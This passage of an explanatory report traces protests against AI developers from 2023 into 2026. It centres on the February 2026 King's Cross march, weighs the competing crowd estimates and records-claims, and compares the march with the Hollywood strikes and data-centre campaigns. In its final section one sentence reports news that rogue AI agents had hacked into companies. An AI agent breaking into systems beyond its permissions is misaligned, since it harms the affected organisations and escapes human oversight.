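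The paper promises politically neutral language and a more measured tone than most campaigns use, partly to attract people who have never protested before. The chants about tech bros didn't fit that promise well, and neither did the politics of some of the groups alongside PauseAI. The volunteer who wrote Extinction Rebellion UK's account linked the march to her movement's three demands and to a wider struggle against the concentration of power in technology, fossil fuels, finance and the military. She called Extinction Rebellion non-partisan, but a conservative who fears superintelligence might not have felt very welcome.

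The pause she wanted also differed from PauseAI's, because it would last only until people had decided together what to build. If the public decided within six months to press ahead, her pause would end then, while PauseAI's would continue.

PauseAI UK welcomes people with other concerns but keeps its own demands separate. This compromise is sensible but limited, because the group can control what its own placards say but not which placards photographers choose or what other speakers say.

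### Broad and narrow protests

Research on other protests suggests that PauseAI was right to see both an opportunity and a risk. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters impress people in power by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested this by showing Belgian politicians television news reports of a demonstration, edited to vary all four. Numbers and unity had the most influence on the politicians' opinions and on what they said they would do.

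A coalition tends to be larger but less united than a single group. Fournes presented the crowd's variety as a kind of unity, since all these different people wanted AI to slow down. But marchers talked to Transformer's reporter about data centres, stolen pictures, memes and being turned into a paperclip, rather than all repeating that one demand.

The evidence on turnout is more favourable. In *Hybrid Activism* (2014), Heaney and Rojas studied American protests against the wars that followed the September 11 attacks. Organisations that combined peace with another cause brought more people to demonstrations than those devoted only to peace. They had better connections with other groups and appealed more to people already active in other movements. Pull the Plug, co-founded by a veteran of Extinction Rebellion, could similarly help PauseAI, many of whose members have never campaigned before,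 draw more people. But the antiwar groups agreed on ending the wars, while PauseAI and Pull the Plug brought two demands to King's Cross, addressed to different people.

The groups later led separate London marches. PauseAI UK called its own March Against AI Extinction for 21 November, while Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion organised the December march, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). They had not necessarily fallen out, since Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited "any and all organisations" with concerns about AI to join in December. The sign-up form offered climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, but people concerned about superintelligence had no bloc of their own and would have had to choose "Other".

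## How did the march compare with earlier protests against AI?

Protests against the companies building advanced AI began in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. For the next two years they rarely drew more than a few dozen people. Strikes and local campaigns that were only partly about AI were far larger and won more.

### The first protests, 2023

PauseAI UK began with a two-man protest outside Google DeepMind on Friday 19 May 2023. In their invitation, Alistair, Colbourn and colleagues hoped for up to 30 people and thought the protest might become weekly. They wanted a worldwide halt to the development of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and promised to stay on the pavement and have "respectful, cooperative conversations". The two protesters, Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller, set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate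 brownies, according to Valentine Jones in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*.

Goldman (2026) writes in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. But PauseAI itself lists the Brussels protest under 23 May, after the ones in London and San Francisco.

The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in a 985-seat hall at University College London. About half a dozen young men stood beside the queue with signs, and one of them accused Altman through a megaphone of having a Messiah complex. Inside, admirers mobbed Altman for selfies. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk* (Kahn, 2023) reports that the protesters were willing to stop chanting and chat with anyone curious. Stewart, a graduate student at the university, had helped to organise them. He said his group wasn't affiliated with PauseAI, but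 he had stood behind a PauseAI banner days earlier.

Stewart told Kahn that AI threatened jobs, spread misinformation and was biased, and that in the slightly longer term it might threaten humanity's existence. He was already combining the two camps' concerns in the first week of protests.

London had at least four more small protests that June and July. On 29 June, protesters targeted the government's Office for AI. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just set up a £100 million safety taskforce, but had also said it should "dramatically speed up UK AI capability". The protesters wanted him to pause the development of more dangerous systems instead (PauseAI, 2023).

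### The protests around Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. PauseAI and its partners protested beforehand, on 21 October, in London, San Francisco, Boston, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. They advertised the protests in a post called *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. At the London protest, in Parliament Square, Stewart was worried about surveillance and courts using AI to decide sentences, as well as extinction (Foot, 2023, *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*).

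In a reply to that post, someone who attended in San Francisco counted 30 to 40 people and already knew about 80% of them through local circles of people who study or worry about AI risk. The attendee didn't think PauseAI had yet started an independent protest movement. Two or three thousand people may have walked or driven past. The organiser said that each San Francisco protest cost only about $2,000, not counting her salary. The attendee, who valued many of the protesters' time at $100 an hour or more, thought the true cost was over $10,000.

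Many people in the AI safety camp also disliked protesting. One of them argued that a protest works just as well for a bad cause as for a good one, reduces an argument to what fits on a poster, and makes it harder for a movement to change its mind. This critic thought anyone who knew about AI safety would do more good by reading or writing papers. Someone else replied that most people outside the technology industry had never heard a serious case for extinction risk, and that if they met it only as an academic argument and never saw anyone angry about it, they would assume nobody really believed it. That reply is persuasive, but it depends on enough people turning up to be noticed.

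Some researchers found PauseAI too confrontational in 2023, but another supporter worried that left-wing activists would find it too timid. The supporter was reluctant to share the invitation with them, expecting them to think a limit on models "stronger than GPT-4" was a feeble demand. They would want to know why the protesters weren't asking OpenAI to delete GPT-4 as well.

On 1 November a small group, about 20 people according to a commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK*, went to Bletchley Park itself in the rain. Rowley (2023) wrote in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* that high metal fences and roadblocks kept everyone too far back to see the grass. Police patrolled on foot, on bicycles and on horseback. The government had already rejected the group's main demand, a pause, which Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had said "would be premature".

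Placards at Bletchley read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer", and PauseAI used a slightly shorter version at King's Cross. Its main demand at King's Cross also dated from Bletchley, more than two years earlier, when it asked companies to be "vocal about supporting a pause in principle" (PauseAI, 2023).

### From OpenAI's door to Google DeepMind's

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its rules, and the press then reported that it was working with the Pentagon. On the evening of 12 February, dozens of people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters as staff were leaving. They asked the engineers to quit and the company to drop its military clients, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. Two years later, Irina Tavera also linked AI companies to the Pentagon at King's Cross, outside OpenAI's London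 office.

PauseAI's American branch ran the protest with No AGI, and the two groups disagreed about the long-term aim. PauseAI would accept artificial general intelligence if developers could make it safe. Sam Kirchner, who ran No AGI, didn't want anyone to build it at all, partly because he thought people would lose their sense of purpose. The coalition was small, and both groups worried mainly about future AI.

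The next international protest was on 13 May 2024, before the second AI summit, which was held in Seoul. About 20 people, mostly young men, protested outside the science and technology department in London, and others protested in San Francisco, New York, Berlin, Rome, Ottawa and a few other cities. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, the London protesters chanted that they wanted safe AI but hesitated over when they wanted it. Someone suggested "Later?", and the group switched to "Pause AI", which they could demand immediately.

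Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, told Wired that she wanted a "broad church" including artists, writers and copyright owners. She argued that campaigners needn't decide which harm mattered most, because a pause would address them all. That was too optimistic about the image generators already in use. Miller said he had spoken to artists who had lost income to AI, and called their problems "signs of much more dangerous things to come". The thinking behind the 2026 coalition was therefore in place by 2024, but PauseAI's own people were still speaking for the artists.

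Turnout in London was no higher the following winter. On Sunday 9 February 2025, just before a summit in Paris, around 20 people met in Parliament Square to call for a treaty to pause AI. Miller later said he had been busy and had put much less work into this protest than into others. He thinks attendance always depends heavily on how much organising he does, so the size of these crowds may not be a good measure of public opinion.

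The protest on Monday 30 June 2025 was larger and made much narrower demands. At the Seoul summit, Google had promised to test its models rigorously and to be open about the process, including any role for governments. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It published a short document about a month later, but wouldn't say whether any government had tested the model. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) asks the company to define when a model counts as "deployed", to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. These demands fell well short of a pause, and Google could have agreed to them without waiting for its rivals.

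Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* confirms that campaigners staged a mock trial of the company on its doorstep. One of them, Louis Bergman, had flown in from Philadelphia and wanted AI companies to be regulated like meat packers or hairdressers. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, talked about graduates losing entry-level work to AI and called it "a cross-class issue".

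PauseAI had expected more than 100 people (Foot, in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*). Estimates of turnout range from a few dozen to about 75. The crowd was also less local than it might have looked, because PauseAI had just brought about 60 volunteers from around the world to London for its first conference. PauseAI UK says it has used such events to fill protests held at about the same time. If most of those volunteers marched, they would have been most of the crowd.

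The complaint did spread beyond the protest. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that it became the subject of PauseAI's open letter from British politicians that August. A couple of months later, Google let the AI Security Institute test its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. PauseAI UK lists this among its achievements, though Google may have had other reasons for allowing the test.

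### Blockades and hunger strikes

Some campaigners thought this was too polite. In 2024 PauseAI members were discussing online whether to hold sit-ins or chain themselves to company doors. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, said he wasn't the type to lead a movement that "isn't completely legal". Kirchner and another former PauseAI volunteer, Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law peacefully. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI that year to demand a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence.

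Stop AI says its members blocked the road in front of an OpenAI office in San Francisco on 12 September 2024, and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. On 22 February 2025, members ran a steel chain through the door handles of OpenAI's headquarters, padlocked it and sat down in front. Police told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the police detained several of them and cut the chain (San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business*).

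KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* notes that the blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it can't have delayed OpenAI's work by much. It mostly brought the group publicity and a trial. Members admitted blocking the doors but planned to argue necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. In November 2025 a member of their legal team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

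The defence failed in 2026, when a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old who had taught computer science for more than 40 years, on all four charges, even though Stuart Russell had testified for her side. The judge dismissed one of the charges on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to two weeks in jail. Her lawyer expected her to serve one week. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said of the verdict, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

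By then Stop AI had lost one of its founders, Kirchner. In November 2025 the group said that he had assaulted a member and that it feared he might get hold of a weapon. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over threats that the authorities believed had come from him. Kirchner said he was no longer part of the group. Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent.

PauseAI US has strict rules to prevent anything of the kind. Its organisers check every sign and reject any that might suggest violence, such as a picture of blood, and one volunteer is assigned to keep the pavement clear (*OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*). The King's Cross march was closer to this approach than to Stop AI's, although it held up traffic.

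Three men went on hunger strike in September 2025. Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and the other two outside Google DeepMind in London, as The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported two weeks in. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days, according to KALW (2025). One of the men in London, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, stopped after about a week because of his health. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other big companies agreed to do the same. Hassabis gave roughly that answer at Davos four months later. PauseAI made the same request at King's Cross, but without a hunger strike.

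The table lists the main protests directed at advanced AI, with the King's Cross march for comparison.

| Date | Place and target | Organiser | Main demand | Tactic | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | Nothing beyond GPT-4 | Stall and leaflets | 2 |
| 24 May 2023 | Sam Altman's talk, London | Alistair Stewart's group | Pause until AI is safe | Signs and megaphone | About 6 |
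| 21 October 2023 | Governments, in seven cities | PauseAI and partners | Ban superintelligence | Rallies | 30–40 in San Francisco |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | PauseAI | Immediate pause | Placards at the fence | About 20 |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI US, No AGI | End military work and halt AGI | Appeals to staff | Dozens |
| 13 May 2024 | Governments, in several countries | PauseAI | Pause and binding treaties | Rallies and leaflets | About 20 in London |
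| September 2024 – February 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI | Permanent ban | Blockades | Small groups |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square, London | PauseAI UK | Treaty to pause AI | Rally | About 20 |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | Keep safety promises | Mock trial | A few dozen to 75 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | Individuals | End the AI race | Hunger strikes | 3 |
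| 28 February 2026 | Four companies, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug | Pause in principle; citizens' assemblies | March and discussion | About 300 |

### The Hollywood strikes

Far more people had already gone on strike in disputes that included AI. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America walked out on 2 May 2023, before PauseAI's first protest, and stayed out for 148 days. The dispute was mainly over pay from streaming and the size of writing teams, but the writers also wanted limits on AI. The studios first rejected the limits and offered an annual meeting about technology instead.

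The writers won much more than an annual meeting. Under the contract that ended their strike, a studio can't treat AI as a writer or use AI-generated text to reduce a human writer's credit or pay. It can't force writers to use AI, and it must tell them if any material it gives them was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The contract didn't settle whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts.

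Hollywood's actors went on strike on 14 July for 118 days. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, had about 160,000 members, though many weren't working on films or television then. They won a rule that studios need an actor's consent to make or use a digital replica, and usually have to pay the actor for it. Studios can still use wholly artificial performers, but must tell the union and give it a chance to bargain. About 78% of those who voted accepted the deal. Some who voted against it thought the union should have held out for a ban on artificial performers.

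The same union's next big strike, against video-game companies from July 2024 to June 2025, was mainly about AI. Voice actors and motion-capture performers won similar protection and the right to withdraw consent for new uses of their replicas during a strike.

The unions succeeded where PauseAI's early protests hadn't because they could stop production, and each extra week cost the studios money. Protesters outside Google DeepMind have nothing comparable to withhold. An AI company's own engineers are the ones with that sort of power, so the appeal to OpenAI's staff in February 2024 was more practical than it may have looked. The unions also asked for less. They wanted their employers to use AI fairly, and didn't ask the companies that make it to stop.

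British actors were preparing to use the same kind of leverage shortly before the King's Cross march. In a non-binding ballot in December 2025, members of the actors' union Equity said almost unanimously that they were willing to refuse digital scanning on set to secure protection from AI.

### Artists, data centres and war

Artists without a strong union had to find other ways to protest. In February 2025 more than 1,000 British musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios to protest against the government's opt-out plan for AI training. That April, dozens of authors gathered in King's Cross and went to Meta's office to complain about its use of pirated books. The 2026 marchers protested at the same office, among others, ten months later. The authors' grievance was similar to that of the picture-book illustrators.

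Similar protests took place abroad. In June 2025, animators demonstrated at the Annecy animation festival in France, backed by more than 20 unions and other organisations. A month later, voice actors in Mexico City demanded rules on voice cloning after the national electoral institute used a dead colleague's voice without permission.

Opponents of data centres achieved the most. In August 2025, after hundreds of residents had packed public meetings, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a huge proposed data centre, which the city would have supplied with water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits with a design that needed much less water. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, estimated that $18 billion of American projects had been blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Those figures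 probably overstate the campaigners' effect, since projects also fail for ordinary commercial reasons. Still, these campaigners could press councils to refuse permission for a building, an option not open to opponents of new AI models, which needed no permission in Britain or America.

Other protests were about what particular customers did with the technology. From 2024, current and former Microsoft employees campaigned against the company's sales to the Israeli military, and several lost their jobs. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The employees had kept up pressure on the company, but the newspaper's evidence was probably decisive.

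The crowds at these events often had very mixed complaints too. When President Trump spoke at an energy and AI summit in Pittsburgh in July 2025, protesters objected to data centres, the AI race, big companies and Trump himself.

### What was new in February 2026

The main change at King's Cross was that Pull the Plug, a group from the AI ethics camp, helped to lead the march. PauseAI had talked about jobs, bias and artists since its first week, but at earlier protests it had chosen the demands and issued the invitations. Pull the Plug brought its own supporters, speakers and demand, so PauseAI could no longer decide what the protest was about.

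The format was new for PauseAI as well. Its earlier London protests had mostly stayed in one place, usually outside a single company or government building, so the speakers could concentrate on one target. In June 2025, they made a specific accusation about one model. Marching past four companies made a better spectacle, but the protesters couldn't put such a precise question to any of them. PauseAI also timed the 2025 protest for late on a Monday afternoon, when DeepMind's staff might be leaving. The 2026 march was on a Saturday, which suited people with jobs and families.

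The closing people's assembly was another change, since earlier protesters had made speeches, chanted and sometimes gone for a drink.

The march was probably the first protest for many who came. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that a large fraction of the group's members were new to grassroots campaigning, which makes its protests more interesting to journalists. The LessWrong author was one of these newcomers, though Pull the Plug's side included Extinction Rebellion veterans. Few of the marchers seem to have come from the same social circle, which is a better sign of change. In San Francisco in 2023, one person could recognise about four-fifths of the protesters, while the marchers who gave interviews at King's Cross had much less in common.

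## How many people marched, and was it the largest such protest?

The King's Cross march probably had about 300 people at its peak. Nobody seems to have counted them individually, and the published figures range from 100 to "thousands". Some of the difference arises because the figures cover different parts of the day.

| Source | Number of people | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | The opening rally |
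| MIT Technology Review | A couple of hundred | The march |
| Real Media | Around a couple of hundred | The visits to the four offices |
| Salleh | Nearly 300 | The gathering outside OpenAI |
| The LessWrong author | About 300 | Everyone who turned up |
| Transformer | 300 | The peak |
| PauseAI | More than 300 | The march |
| Pull the Plug | 500 | The whole day, including the assembly |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | Thousands | The march |

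Evans saw the hundred people on Pentonville Road before the march set off, when others may still have been arriving, and he gave no figure for the march itself. The LessWrong author, who spent the afternoon there, was 80% confident that the number was between 200 and 500. sayyesdono wrote "a few hundred people".

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK explained the figure of 300 when a commenter questioned it under *One year of PauseAI UK*. He wrote that PauseAI's numbers usually reflect the most people present at any one time, not everyone who joined at some point. He called the 300 "highly uncertain" because this was the group's first crowd too big for anyone to see all at once. He still thought it reasonably conservative, since Pull the Plug had estimated 500. The press release had given the figure as "more than 300", which presents a rough estimate as a minimum.

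### How to count a crowd

The usual way to estimate the size of a stationary crowd is to multiply the area it fills by its density. A loose crowd has about one person per square metre and a dense one has two or more. The area is easy to measure on a map, so most of the error comes from the density. If a crowd fills 200 square metres of pavement, assuming one person per square metre gives an estimate of 200 people, while assuming one and a half gives 300.

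Marchers are easier to count as they pass a fixed point. In 1984 a Home Office minister told Parliament that the Metropolitan Police put teams of officers with adding machines at the start and end of a route (Hansard, 1984). If a march is too big for that, counters can take samples. Columbia Journalism Review describes how students in Lisbon in 2010 counted the protesters who passed them in ten seconds, about as long as anyone could concentrate, then scaled that number up to the time the whole march took.

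The two methods can give different figures for the same protest. On 18 November 2001 the police counted 12,000 people leaving Hyde Park on a march against the war in Afghanistan, then used crowd density to estimate that 15,000 were in Trafalgar Square, where the march ended (Hansard 2001). One of the figures may have been wrong, or 3,000 people may have joined along the way or gone straight to the square.

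Either method can at least rule out an implausible claim. Full Fact (2019), a British fact-checking charity, used both to test a claim that 2 million people had joined a march in London that October. The route and assembly area together could have held only 200,000 to 400,000 people at the density visible in photographs. Because people come and go, the experts also calculated how many could have passed through the narrowest point, which was 20 metres wide, during the march.

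One volunteer with a hand counter on York Way could have counted a few hundred marchers. If 300 people walk six abreast with a metre and a half between rows, the column is 75 metres long and passes a lamp-post in a minute or two.

### Is there a police figure?

The Metropolitan Police doesn't appear to have published an estimate for the King's Cross march, although PauseAI had promised to liaise with officers beforehand. The New Statesman reported in 2019 that the force had stopped publishing such numbers, partly because protesters suspected it of deliberately under-counting them. Parallel Parliament records that when an MP or peer asked why it had stopped, the Home Office replied that the decision was for the police.

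The Metropolitan Police still gives figures for some very large protests. It put a pro-Palestinian march on 11 November 2023 at about 300,000 people, and explained its method in reply to a freedom of information request. Officers judged the number from reports of how much space the crowd filled and how dense it was, which came from commanders on the ground, street cameras and a helicopter. The force said it wanted only an approximation to help its commanders. It is unlikely to send a helicopter to count 300 people, but an officer may have noted down a number at the King's Cross march, and someone could find out through a similar request.

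### Why honest counts differ

Suppose that 200 people are at the rally at noon and another 100 join before the march reaches Meta. Later, 100 people go home and 100 others arrive, some of them only for the assembly and the free meal. A reporter who counts at noon would correctly report 200 people, one who counts outside Meta would correctly report 300, and an organiser who includes everyone who came would correctly report 400.

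Something similar may have happened on a much larger scale in Milan in April 2015, at a march marking the 70th anniversary of Italy's liberation. *Estimation of Static and Dynamic Urban Populations with Mobile Network Metadata* (2018) used mobile phone records to estimate that 37,000 people were there at the peak. The official total was 50,000 and an unofficial one was 60,000. The researchers suspected that many people had left the four-hour march before others joined it.

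If they were right, the total in Milan was between 35% and 62% higher than the peak. With the same proportions, a peak of 300 at King's Cross would mean a total of roughly 405 to 490. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is slightly above that range, and the Milan totals may have been too high. A total of 500 also seems a bit generous because only about 70 people seem to have taken part in the assembly, and most of them had presumably marched. Even if none of them had, reaching 500 would require another 130 people to have joined or left along the route without being there at the peak.

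Estimates based on sign-ups are similar. PauseAI's sign-ups imply that it brought about 170 people. If Pull the Plug also brought 170, the total would be 340 with no overlap between the groups, or 255 if half of each group had come for both. These totals rest on several guesses, but they don't depend on eyewitness estimates of the crowd.

The evidence therefore supports a peak of 200 to 400 people, with 300 as the best guess, and a total of perhaps 300 to 500 over the day.

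The Extinction Rebellion volunteer's figure of "thousands" doesn't fit the other evidence. It would mean at least 2,000 people, four times the highest figure any organiser claimed, and at six abreast they would have formed a column half a kilometre long. She was probably not being dishonest. She describes walking near the front, where the size was hard to judge because most of the crowd was behind her and she could see it only from head height. People inside even a fairly small crowd tend to guess too high, according to the New Statesman's *How can you tell how big a protest march is?* (2019). The text credited to Extinction Rebellion UK that Salleh reposted a month later gives the number as "nearly 300".

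Watson and Yip observe in *How many were there when it mattered?* (2011) that one side usually inflates the size of a protest to justify the cause and the other side understates it. This explains the highest and lowest estimates for the King's Cross march quite well, but not the figures in between. Real Media supported the march but gave one of the lowest numbers.

### Was it the largest?

Campaigners and journalists made different claims about the record. In its press release, PauseAI called the march "the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI". On its event page, it had predicted the "largest ever protest focused exclusively on the risks of AI". *One year of PauseAI UK* repeats that wording but also calls the march, without qualification, "the largest AI protest in the world". Transformer called it only the biggest AI protest in the UK, and some coverage called it only "one of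 the biggest".

The claim is true of protests against the companies that build advanced AI, whichever count of the march is correct. The largest earlier one, outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, drew about 75 people by the highest estimate. Even the hundred people Evans saw at the King's Cross rally would exceed that.

PauseAI's protests of October 2023 are harder to compare because they took place in seven cities at once. If every city had matched the higher estimate of 40 people for San Francisco, the total would have been 280, close to the King's Cross figure, but most of the other cities probably drew fewer than 40.

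If the comparison includes protests not mainly aimed at AI companies, the word "specifically" still excludes the Hollywood strikes of 2023, which involved far more people but were mostly about pay. The video-game performers' strike of 2024–25 is harder to exclude because it was mainly about AI. It was a labour dispute rather than a march, but picketing is a form of protest, and a busy picket could easily have drawn a few hundred people.

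A September 2024 rally in Seoul against sexual deepfakes is even harder to exclude. Thousands of women attended, about 6,000 by the organisers' count, and even a tenth of that number would be twice the crowd at King's Cross. The women wanted the police to catch the people who made and shared the images, so one could say the protest was about sexual abuse and AI was only the tool. On that reading, PauseAI's wording, "focused specifically on AI", is just about defensible. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer's claim of "the biggest ever protest about the use of AI" is still wrong, because making deepfakes is a use of AI.

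The most careful-sounding wording, "focused exclusively on the risks of AI", excludes the strikes and the campaigns against data centres, which were partly about pay or local water supplies. Read strictly, it would also exclude the King's Cross march. Rachael Kent's speech there was about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI, and many marchers were worried about the same data centres. A campaign can't fairly apply this test to other protests while counting everyone with a grievance against the technology industry in its own crowd.

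The claim that the march was the largest of its kind is safer if limited to Britain, but an earlier protest may have been as big. In August 2020, after A-level exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, hundreds of students protested in Westminster against an algorithm that had lowered many of the grades their teachers had predicted. Most people wouldn't call the algorithm AI, because it was a fairly simple statistical formula that didn't learn from data in the way modern AI does. But they would recognise the students' complaint that a machine had made an important decision about them without anyone asking their opinion.

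The march is probably best described as the largest protest up to then against the companies developing advanced AI. "One of the biggest" is true on almost any definition, but it is vague. The largest is now PauseAI's own march on 21 November 2026, which Mills put at around 1,000 people.

Some other claims about the march were weaker. Pull the Plug advertised it on the sign-up form as "the first-ever AI march in the UK", but dozens of authors had already walked from King's Cross to Meta's office in April 2025 to protest about AI training. Miller said in the press release that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last", but PauseAI UK's protest in February 2025 drew about 20 people, no more than its London protest the previous May.

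The movement was also young enough that a small crowd could set a record. Foot (2023), in *Watch out! The robots are coming*, reported that the two men outside Google DeepMind in May 2023 had called their protest the first ever demonstration against artificial intelligence. In February 2026, a crowd of 76 would still have been enough to set a record.

### How big are other London marches?

London regularly has protests hundreds of times the size of this one. O’Neill, in *Did ‘millions’ attend the Unite the Kingdom rally?*, compares police estimates with organisers' claims for several of them, including two rival marches on the same Saturday in May 2026. One was a nationalist rally led by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson, and the other commemorated the Nakba, the displacement of Palestinians in 1948. For a march in March 2019 that called for another vote on Brexit, Full Fact's *There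 almost certainly weren’t a million people on the People’s Vote march* (2019) relies on crowd experts instead of the police. Robinson's claim of three million for his earlier rally comes from Full Fact's *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?*

| March | Police or expert estimate | Organisers' claim |
|---|---|---|
| Against the Iraq war, February 2003 | 750,000 | Up to 2 million |
| People's Vote, March 2019 | 312,000–400,000 | 1 million |
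| Pro-Palestinian march, November 2023 | 300,000 | About 800,000 |
| Unite the Kingdom, September 2025 | 150,000 | 3 million |
| Unite the Kingdom, May 2026 | 60,000 | "Millions" |
| Nakba Day, May 2026 | 15,000–20,000 | 250,000 |
| King's Cross, February 2026 | None published | More than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) |

The AI campaigners' claim was unusually restrained compared with those for the other marches. Organisers of those marches claimed at least two and a half times as many people as the police or experts estimated, and sometimes more than ten times as many. Pull the Plug's figure was less than twice the estimated peak, and it covered a longer period.

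The New Statesman suggests picturing crowds in terms of British cinemas, which hold about 250 people when full. The King's Cross march would have filled one, with some people left over, while Robinson's rally in May 2026 would have filled 240. The regular pro-Palestinian demonstrations were also far larger than the march against AI, even after their numbers fell. A senior officer quoted in Newswav's *Met Police ‘didn’t get everything right’* said that they had shrunk to between 5,000 and 10,000 people by May 2024, and they were still happening every third weekend.

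## Did protests against AI keep growing after February 2026?

Protests kept growing in London. PauseAI UK drew about 1,000 people on 21 November 2026, roughly three times the February crowd, and hundreds joined the December march two weeks later. Growth is much less evident in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Campaigners held at least four protests there between March and September, and the largest drew a crowd in the low hundreds.

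### San Francisco, March to July

On 3 March, three days after the King's Cross march, about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters against its new contract with the Pentagon. They belonged to QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using ChatGPT, and chanted "we don't want a robot war!" They urged OpenAI's staff to resign, in chants and in chalk on the street.

The marchers Transformer interviewed at King's Cross had not been following the Pentagon dispute. That dispute prompted the San Francisco protest, but the protesters described in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* still had little in common. Most of those interviewed used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Claude. A software engineer was mainly upset about how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic. A retired teacher hated billionaires. He also feared humanoid robots like the one on a nearby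 placard, until the reporter told him the picture was an AI-generated joke.

David Krueger, a computer scientist who believes AI could cause human extinction, told the reporter he wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition". The reporter left wondering whether one existed. Three dozen people was a poor turnout given that posts about quitting ChatGPT had been getting tens of thousands of upvotes on Reddit that week, but QuitGPT had organised the protest in a hurry and held it on a working day.

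The organisers of the next San Francisco march demanded only that the heads of AI companies say publicly that they would stop if governments could get everyone else to stop too, which is almost exactly PauseAI's pause in principle. The group, called Stop the AI Race, included Michaël Trazzi, one of the hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind in 2025. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) gives the planned date as 21 March and the targets as Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

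One of the speakers later wrote *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, which puts the crowd at roughly 150, half the peak at King's Cross. The title refers only to AI safety protests, and the speaker guesses in a footnote that protests with other motives, such as opposition to data centres, had been bigger. The guess was right, since Platformer mentions 200 people marching on Virginia's state capital over data centres in February.

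The speaker thought most of the marchers believed AI was quite likely to kill everyone. Such people had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's, so getting them onto the street was an achievement. But virtually all seemed to know somebody else who was going. The speaker compared recruiting marchers to filling a bar for a friend's band, where posters bring in hardly anyone. Afterwards, about 50 marchers relaxed in a park among hundreds of people who had not marched. The speaker watched a group there tape a friend to a tree for his birthday and cover him in liquids and powders, and wished the march had been as hard to ignore.

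Stop the AI Race marched again on Saturday 11 July, from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. The writer Robin Sloan estimated the crowd in the "low hundreds", so it could have been anywhere from the same size as in March to twice as large. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he would not have joined a march with the vague message "AI BAD". He came because the campaign had one clear demand that the companies could conceivably meet. The Extinction Rebellion veterans at King's Cross came for much broader reasons, so a narrow demand probably attracts some people and loses others.

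### The September surge

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI was advancing so fast that it could soon wipe out humanity. Newspapers also reported that rogue AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had hacked into companies. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. Earlier in the year, Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers were helping PauseAI UK behind the scenes for more than three hours a month.

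PauseAI UK called an emergency protest outside Downing Street, the prime minister's office and home. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student, helped to organise it. She had put her degree on hold because she thought AI might cause human extinction within two years, and she told Huck, "I do cry about it a few times a week." Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) puts it on the Wednesday. Foot is more likely to be right, because he quotes what Miller told him there. It is unclear how many people came.

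Miller told Foot that PauseAI was asking for something easier than action on climate change, because nobody would have to use less energy. "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI," he said. But that wouldn't be easy for companies whose investors expect the next generation to make them money.

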